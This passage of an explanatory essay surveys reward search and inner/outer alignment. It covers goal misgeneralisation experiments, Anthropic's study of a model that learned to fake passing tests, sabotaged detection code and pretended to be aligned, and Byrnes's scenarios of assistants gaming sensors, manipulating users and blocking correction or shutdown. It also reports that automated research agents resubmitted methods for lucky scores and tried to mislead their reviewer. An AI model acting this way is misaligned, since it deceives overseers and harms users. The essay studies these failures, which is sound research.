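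Some of the failures that Hubinger and colleagues describe therefore have close parallels in reward searches. One is "suboptimality alignment", in which a system behaves well only because of a flaw in its reasoning. Their example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. The nearly blind bird's novelty reward similarly worked well because the bird had a bad model of its world.

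They also expect a model to acquire proxy goals because proxies save it the work of inferring what serves the base objective. A bounded agent does better with a reward found by search for much the same reason.

### What a separate reward makes possible

Hubinger and colleagues feared an objective that would be hidden in the weights of a trained network. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained that watching the network's behaviour during training would not reveal this objective, because models with different goals can behave identically throughout training, as in the maze with red doors. He argued that predicting which of these models training will produce requires considering the model's internals and which kinds of internals the training process favours.

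A selected reward is usually a separate component, so developers can read it, run it on awkward cases, compare it with another reward, or change it and train a new robot. Reducing the room bonus from 0.05 to 0.01 is much easier than making an equally precise change to a goal spread across a network's weights.

The separation is most useful when the agent plans with the reward directly, as Sorg's birds did. The agent then compares its plans by that reward, which leaves little room for a learning gap. As a possible safeguard, Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest building in a powerful planning algorithm and training a separate part of the system to predict the base objective. That part would have to predict accurately, even where a wrong prediction would lead to a better policy.

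An outer search keeps an inaccurate reward whenever the inaccuracy leads to a better policy. The objective is explicit, but nothing in the search makes it accurate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even when a model is trained to predict the objective, its training data don't determine its predictions on other inputs.

The advantage shrinks if the search passes on more than the reward, as population-based training does, or if the reward is hard to interpret, like Zheng and colleagues' recurrent network, whose output depends on an agent's whole history. It nearly disappears if the search finds a complete update rule, as with LPG.

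A network can also develop a learning procedure of its own. RL² describes a network trained by reinforcement learning and reports that the network was itself doing reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues cite RL² and consider such work the closest that existing research had come to mesa-optimisation. Any objective this inner procedure has is hidden in the network's weights, even if the reward used to train the network is a single line of code.

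Finally, a network trained in the usual way doesn't use its reward after training ends, so correcting the reward has no effect until someone trains the network again. According to Byrnes, developers today train an agent, see what it does, and, if they don't like the result, turn it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this loop to fail with an agent that plans well enough to foresee the correction and has a goal that the correction would frustrate.

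In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes adds that a reward can correct an agent's view of a plan only after the agent has carried out the plan. That is too late if the agent planned to copy itself elsewhere or edit the reward function.

### Wrong goals from correct rewards

The learning gap would remain even if the specification and selection gaps were closed. The best-known evidence comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the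 coin and ran to the end.

The agents had two parts, a policy and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, peaking just before the agent passed the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. The policy and the critic had apparently learned two different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

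The raw score can make such a failure look like partial success, because an agent that only runs to the right will often hit the coin on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials (not counting cases where the red line blocked the way). The reward was correct for every maze in training, but it was consistent with either colour or shape being what mattered.

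An agent can learn a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly in training. In a third game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing how probable the agent's path is under two mixtures, one of agents that pursue some reward and one of fixed rules for acting that have no goal. They define goal misgeneralisation as a case where the agent earns little reward in the new environment but its path is more probable under the goal-directed mixture. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that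 got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same kind of failure when only the length of the task changed. Their agent collected apples in a grid world with monsters, and could pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. An agent trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. Training in 100-step episodes was enough to fix this.

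An agent can also bring about the new situation itself. In another of their worlds, agents earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As the agents became good at chopping, they usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before they learned restraint. When the minimum regrowth rate was zero, the trees never came back.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. One exception was an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following even though it could see its own negative rewards, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

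Varying the training levels helped in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of them made agents much more likely to go for it. A reward search can also score agents on levels that differ from those they trained on. It would then favour rewards whose agents still go for the coin when it moves. This would improve only the kinds of generalisation that the designers thought to test.

### When a model learns to cheat

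The agents in these experiments were small and had a correct reward. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) studied what a large language model learns from a reward it can hack. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to make its code appear to pass the tests without solving the problem.

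The model also began to misbehave in ways that had never earned it reward, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent.

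On either reading, the cheating is an outer failure, since the tests were both the measure of success and the source of reward. The sabotage is an inner failure, because no reward encouraged it. An outer failure can therefore lead to an inner one, which is another reason to worry about a search whose outer objective can be gamed. The search may select a reward that teaches the agent to cheat, and the agent may generalise from cheating to worse behaviour.

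One remedy was to describe reward hacking as acceptable in the training prompts. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. The reward function and the cheating it rewarded were the same, so nobody could have predicted from the reward alone that the model would generalise so differently. The researchers had supplied the information about cheating and chosen vulnerable tasks, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect.

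### Does every link have to match?

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, objects to the whole plan of writing an objective that captures what we want and then getting an agent to adopt it. He argues that a reward is a tool for shaping an agent, like a chisel, and "your chisel doesn't also have to look like the statue". A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats help teach the dog to stand, even though the trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake.

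In another of Turner's examples, a person watches an agent through a window and presses a reward button when it reaches a gold coin. The agent could fool the person by covering the window with a fake picture. If training has produced an agent that wants gold coins, this flaw doesn't matter, because the agent doesn't care about the button. An agent that wanted the reward itself would have a reason to look for such flaws. Turner therefore thinks perfect inner alignment to a reward is unnecessary and undesirable. He cites human values, which don't simply track the brain's reward signals, as evidence that good values can arise without it.

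This objection applies especially well to searched rewards. A search scores a reward only by the agent it produces, and a novelty bonus can help train a good agent even though nobody wants a robot that values novelty. Byrnes, who finds the distinction between inner and outer alignment useful, agrees that a perfect match can be harmful. If the can robot predicted its reward perfectly, it would learn that triggering the bin's sensor at every step yields far more reward than collecting cans. This would improve its inner alignment, by Byrnes's definition, but make it a worse robot.

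Turner also doubts that it is wise to demand good behaviour in every possible situation. Suppose an AI that cares about people is trained on scenarios designed to tempt it out of its laboratory. In one, it believes that someone outside will die unless it leaves without permission, so it leaves, and training penalises it. The penalty could weaken the concern for people that its designers wanted to preserve.

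Turner argues that being able to prove things about a quantity doesn't make it the right quantity to study. This answers an imagined opponent, who raises the natural objection that there is little left to prove without a match between objectives. The opponent points to the large body of work on regret bounds and to theorems on how to shape a reward while preserving its optimal policies, including one that Turner had proved.

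Turner is right that a good result doesn't require a match at every link. The bound that adds up the errors along the chain gives a sufficient condition, and it can greatly overestimate the shortfall. If the return under the selected reward can differ from the can count by the equivalent of 30 cans a week, the bound allows a shortfall of 60, even for a robot that bins nearly every can. The theorems are also weaker than they appear in the reply, since many of them are about optimal policies. Some of the agents that Forbes and colleagues trained with provably safe rewards almost never reached their goal.

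But showing that a match is unnecessary doesn't provide another way to get assurance. That would require knowing which goals a given reward produces in a given learner. Turner doesn't expect a precise theory of this in time, but hopes that studying the learning process will still yield useful insights. Such study might produce findings like the Anthropic result about prompts, but researchers had to train the models to discover that result. One reader, commenting on Turner's essay, accepts that rewards work like chisels and concludes that we have even less control over the resulting AI than the older view implied.

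How much a developer loses by giving up the match between the reward and the can count depends on what the guarantee is for. If it is for one finished robot in familiar offices, testing the robot gives better evidence than comparing its reward with the can count. But if the reward will be used to train later, stronger robots, those robots can't be tested yet, and the policies that are optimal under the reward are one of the few things the developer can examine in advance. How much those policies reveal about the later robots depends on how closely strong learners come to maximising their reward, which is the point Turner disputes.

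## Can an outer search be trusted to set the goals of a general intelligence?

The can robot has one job, and its designers can measure its success by counting cans. A general assistant would have a different job for every user, and nobody has written a measure that covers them all. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, propose that an outer loop should work out the reward while the assistant is in use. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience and much less from human text.

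### A reward that users can adjust

The proposal starts from quantities that already exist in the world, such as heart rates, exam results, profits and energy use. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on such consequences "grounded". The usual alternative is to have an expert judge actions before anyone sees their results, which Silver and Sutton argue limits the agent to strategies the expert can appreciate.

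No single signal would suit every user, so a neural network would combine several. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and output the reward. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and an outer loop would adjust the network to raise that satisfaction. User feedback is the outer objective, and the network's current combination of signals is the selected reward.

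Here is how a correction could go, with made-up numbers. The reward per day is

$$w_1 \cdot \frac{\text{steps}}{10{,}000} + w_2 \cdot \frac{\text{hours of sleep}}{8},$$

and the weights start at 1 and 0.2. If the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps 8 hours, the assistant earns 1.0. If it nags the user into walking 25,000 steps on 5 hours of sleep, it earns 2.6. The exhausted user complains, and the outer loop changes the weights to 0.3 and 2. The first routine now earns 2.24 and the second 2.00, so the assistant stops nagging.

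Silver and Sutton think that trial and error of this kind could often correct a misaligned reward step by step. In their example, an agent is maximising paperclips, and signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them. They also expect that an agent could notice when it is causing distress. Finally, they expect that real-world trials, such as drug trials, take time and may slow an AI's self-improvement.

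They concede that none of this guarantees perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own over long periods. This is a problem because the scheme relies on people intervening.

### A family with no good members

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects to the set of rewards that the outer loop can choose from. Suppose the loop picks weights for 100 measured quantities, a set of options that Byrnes calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a better search would not help.

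In the fitness example, the assistant could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker recorded 100,000 steps and the user slept well, the assistant would get a daily reward of 5 under the corrected weights, more than twice its reward for the honest routine. The outer loop could set the weight on steps to zero, but then the assistant would get the most reward by drugging the user. Byrnes also imagines an assistant that forces the user to exercise forever and stops them from switching it off.

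The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but Byrnes supports the premise with examples and an offer to explain how an agent could game any reward function that a reader writes down. These do not prove that every combination is bad. The premise also concerns only very capable agents, which could plan around a repair to their reward.

The two-level design gives such an agent a particular reason to keep the user from complaining. A complaint leads to new weights that will make the assistant stop doing what it now prefers, which is a loss when judged by its first weights. A footnote by Silver and Sutton suggests another reading, in which human feedback is the agent's one overall reward and the combination of signals only helps to maximise it. That agent would have no reason to protect the old weights but, as Byrnes points out, it could get more reward by forcing or manipulating people into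 giving good feedback.

The outer loop could also select for manipulation that no agent planned. On the simulated news site, copying the most accurate recommenders was enough to make the readers change faster.

Silver had defended the idea on a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes. He said that a system whose overall goal is human well-being would switch to a different combination of signals as soon as its paperclips began to cause distress. He did not claim to have the answers and said the problem needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for fewer distress signals can get its reward by changing the people or the measurement. Sutton later answered Byrnes on X, but neither Silver nor Sutton seems to have published the explicit reward function that Byrnes asked for.

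Byrnes's argument applies less directly to language models because they first learn by imitating human text. Byrnes accepts that a model's apparent kindness is some evidence that it is not secretly indifferent to people. An outer loop that only fine-tunes such a model has an advantage over one that has to supply all the model's motives. The size of that advantage depends on how much reinforcement learning then changes the model, and Anthropic's experiment with cheating on programming tasks suggests that it can change the model a good deal.

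Byrnes has since described a more limited job for an outer search. Researchers would first have to use theory to find a family of reward functions in which at least some members lead to good agents. The search could then set the parameters by trial and error, since nobody can predict their best values. People's innate drives, for example, vary in strength, and almost any drive causes serious trouble when it is far too strong or far too weak. Even this tuning would be hard, because the test environment will differ from the real world. It might produce an AI that is compassionate towards other AIs and indifferent to humans.

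Most theorems about searches and selected rewards compare candidates with one another or with a reference. But if Byrnes is right, a designer first needs a proof, or at least a good argument, that the family of candidates contains an acceptable reward for a very capable agent, and no such argument exists yet.

### Why evolution gave people appetites

Natural selection is the only known outer search that has shaped the rewards of a general intelligence. Its outer objective was reproductive success. It selected innate drives, such as hunger, pain and sexual desire, as the reward, and each person's brain learns from them. People don't have a drive to leave as many descendants as possible, which may seem odd, since selection favours only genes that spread.

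*Information, evolution and utility*, by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), explains this with a small model. An agent decides once whether to eat some food. It survives to reproduce with probability $p$ if it eats and $q$ if it refuses. The agent sees a noisy signal of each probability and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and selection can also attach a value $y$ to eating itself. The agent eats if $y$ plus its estimate of $p$ exceeds its estimate of $q$.

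Let Δ be the true difference $p - q$ and δ the agent's estimate of it. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that, if a higher estimate never goes with a lower average true difference, the best bonus satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0.$$

The bonus should be set so that, whenever it leaves the agent undecided, eating and refusing are equally good on average. An agent that interprets its signals correctly does best with no bonus, caring only about success, but one that misreads them will almost always do better with a bonus or a penalty.

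In one of their examples, $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent sees it exactly. The value of $q$ is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1. When the agent estimates the difference as $t$, the true difference is $1/6 + t/2$ on average, so the best bonus is 1/3. The table is calculated from these assumptions and adds a second agent that knows $q$.

| Agent | Success rate, no bonus | Success rate, bonus of 1/3 |
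|---|---|---|
| Has a useless signal about $q$ | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Knows that $q$ is 1/3 | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The bonus recovers almost half of what the first agent loses through ignorance. The second agent is better informed, but with the same bonus it eats the food no matter how dangerous it is, and does worse than the first. This is a known risk with rewards fitted to a bounded agent.

The best bonus need not reflect how valuable food is. It corrects the agent's errors only in close decisions, so selection may push an agent towards eating even if the agent already overrates food on average. A drive can also depend on things that have no effect on survival. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a hunter may judge the dangers of a hunt quite well but the risk of a famine badly. Selection would then favour a hunter who relies more on their own judgement when deciding whether to hunt than when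 deciding whether to eat a steak that is already there. It can do this by making it unpleasant to have an uneaten steak within reach. Someone who saw only that drive would struggle to guess its purpose.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can change people's drives much more easily than it can improve their knowledge. A mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more, whereas a built-in understanding of vitamin A would take a vast number of coordinated changes. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a talk at Simon Fraser University, describes a division of labour in which selection supplies the desire for food, because evolutionary history has established that food is good, and the individual does the searching, because only the individual knows where the food is.

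### Is the human case a warning?

According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI developers work like natural selection rather than like engineers, because they keep whatever internal structures produce the behaviour they want without knowing what those structures are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting AIs to want something other than what the developers intended, just as natural selection produced people who want junk food.

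Soares had earlier illustrated the point with contraception. Selection for reproductive success produced apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became clever enough to reason about reproductive success, they invented condoms instead of starting to pursue it. Soares calls the general pattern, in which capabilities advance rapidly and alignment does not keep up, the "sharp left turn".

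*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) and *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) reject the warning for different reasons. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as success.

| Position | What would count as success | Result in the human case |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | People want what selection scored them on | Failure |
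| Cannell | The score itself is high | Success so far |
| Pope | A trained system keeps its goals in a new environment | Not tested |

By the first standard, the failure is obvious, since very few people try to have as many descendants as they can. But a mismatch between what an agent wants and the outer search's goal does no harm by itself. The can robot may like new rooms and still fill the bin. The mismatch becomes harmful when new abilities or options let the agent get what it wants without serving that goal, as condoms let people have sex without having children. Metoyer's agents went wrong in a similar way when a new action let them meet all their "needs" at once.

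Cannell thinks only the score matters, which for evolution is the number of gene copies. By that measure, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. Cannell argues that if intelligence often broke the link between drives and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that stopped reproducing, but there are none. Individual people who have no children don't count against this, because evolution works on whole populations and through many overlapping drives.

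One reader objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not genes that achieve a high total. Suppose the carriers of a gene always leave 10% more offspring than their neighbours, but the gene's spread means everyone has 30% fewer offspring. The gene will still take over, even if the species then dies out. Cannell answered that humans have done well by any reasonable measure, so the exact definition doesn't matter.

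That answer works only for the past. In an exchange with Cannell, Byrnes noted that human history so far fits many different objectives equally well. Selection could have been maximising copies of DNA molecules, or copies of the same information in any form. If people one day upload their minds to computers and abandon DNA, they will have failed completely by the first measure and succeeded completely by the second. The record also contains only one species with human-level intelligence, and Cannell acknowledges that nobody would be here to discuss it if that species had died out early.

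Even if Cannell is right that evolution succeeded, that success would be of limited use to a developer. A population of apes can reach a high total score even if most individuals fail, but that failure rate is unacceptable when each failure is a very capable AI. Evolution also had no intended goal apart from its score, so its record provides no evidence about the specification gap.

Pope argues that the human case is not an example of the failure people use it to illustrate. Nobody trained humans in the ancestral environment and then released them into the modern one. Each person learns from scratch, so ancient and modern people are separate training runs with much the same reward in different surroundings. To repeat what happened to humans, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

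- build an inner learner whose reward includes no mention of human values;
- give it roughly a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process;
- let it run without supervision or correction.

Pope considers all this absurd as a way to develop AI, and notes that developers don't ordinarily train AI through an outer search over learning processes. But a search for reward functions is such a search. Pope calls the mismatch between human values and reproductive success an easily predicted result of evolution's two-level set-up. In a later discussion, Pope considered a search that keeps a reward F because agents trained on it do well on a criterion C. Pope said that if F rewards only things that tend to accompany C, we should expect new agents trained on F in a new environment to stop doing well on C. Pope's reasoning therefore weakens the warning for ordinary training but supports it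 for rewards found by an outer search.

Reward searches meet Pope's conditions to different degrees. Many selected rewards omit part of the outer objective, and some omit all of it. The gap between how often the inner and outer levels update is usually much smaller than in evolution. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while in Faust and colleagues' search an agent trained for 2 million steps per candidate, and Zheng and colleagues adjusted their reward after every few updates of the agent. The biggest difference is that a developer can intervene during an agent's lifetime, which doesn't happen in evolution. Silver and Sutton's outer loop would intervene continually, which gives it an advantage over evolution as long as the agent doesn't interfere.

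Pope also notes that developers, unlike evolution, could put an estimate of the outer criterion directly into the reward. This would narrow the selection gap, but it would give up some of the benefit of searching and leave the learning gap open.

### Agents that search for alignment methods

A more recent kind of outer search aims at alignment itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents searched over whole training methods, including the data and the loss function, so a reward function was at most one part of a candidate method.

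Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read the others' results, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The agent could not copy the outputs of a stronger model. A method did not count if it clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

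The outer objective used three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the system calculated the method's improvement over the untrained model as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect score. It then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.55 but a geometric mean of 0.32, so a method with a share of 0.4 on all three benchmarks would score higher.

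The gains carried over to tests outside the search. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvement also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations with an automated auditor called Petri, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. The variety of measures seems to have mattered a great deal, much as more varied environments help distinguish one reward from another.

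Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. But the agents also cost far less than the researchers, at roughly $4 an hour each.

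A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its method. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Capable proposers bring a new risk to these searches, because random mutation never tries to deceive a reviewer.

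In an early study, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to align an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples. Because the search optimised the Petri score directly, the score can't also serve as an independent test.

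These results are good evidence that an outer search can reduce a failure that several benchmarks measure, and that the improvement can extend somewhat beyond those benchmarks. They cover ten known failures, mostly in models far weaker than the best available. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning runs on other tasks. They also expect some serious failures to appear only in tasks that take days, where each trial would be too slow for an agent to try hundreds of ideas.

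Without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which failures the next generation of AI will have, and automatically turning a few examples of a new failure into a full test. Either method could help with failures that show early signs. But Byrnes worries most about an agent that behaves well until it has a real chance to escape human control. Both methods would struggle with that case, because developers can't safely give a very capable agent that chance hundreds of times to see what it does.

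People or other models would then have to judge the work by reading it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could fail even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. If the research produces no solution, the developers at least know that they have failed. It is more dangerous if the research looks convincing but contains a serious error that neither the people nor the AIs notice, because the developers would then release the next system in the false belief that it is aligned. An outer search scored by such judges would favour whichever errors they tend to miss, and a longer search would find more of them.
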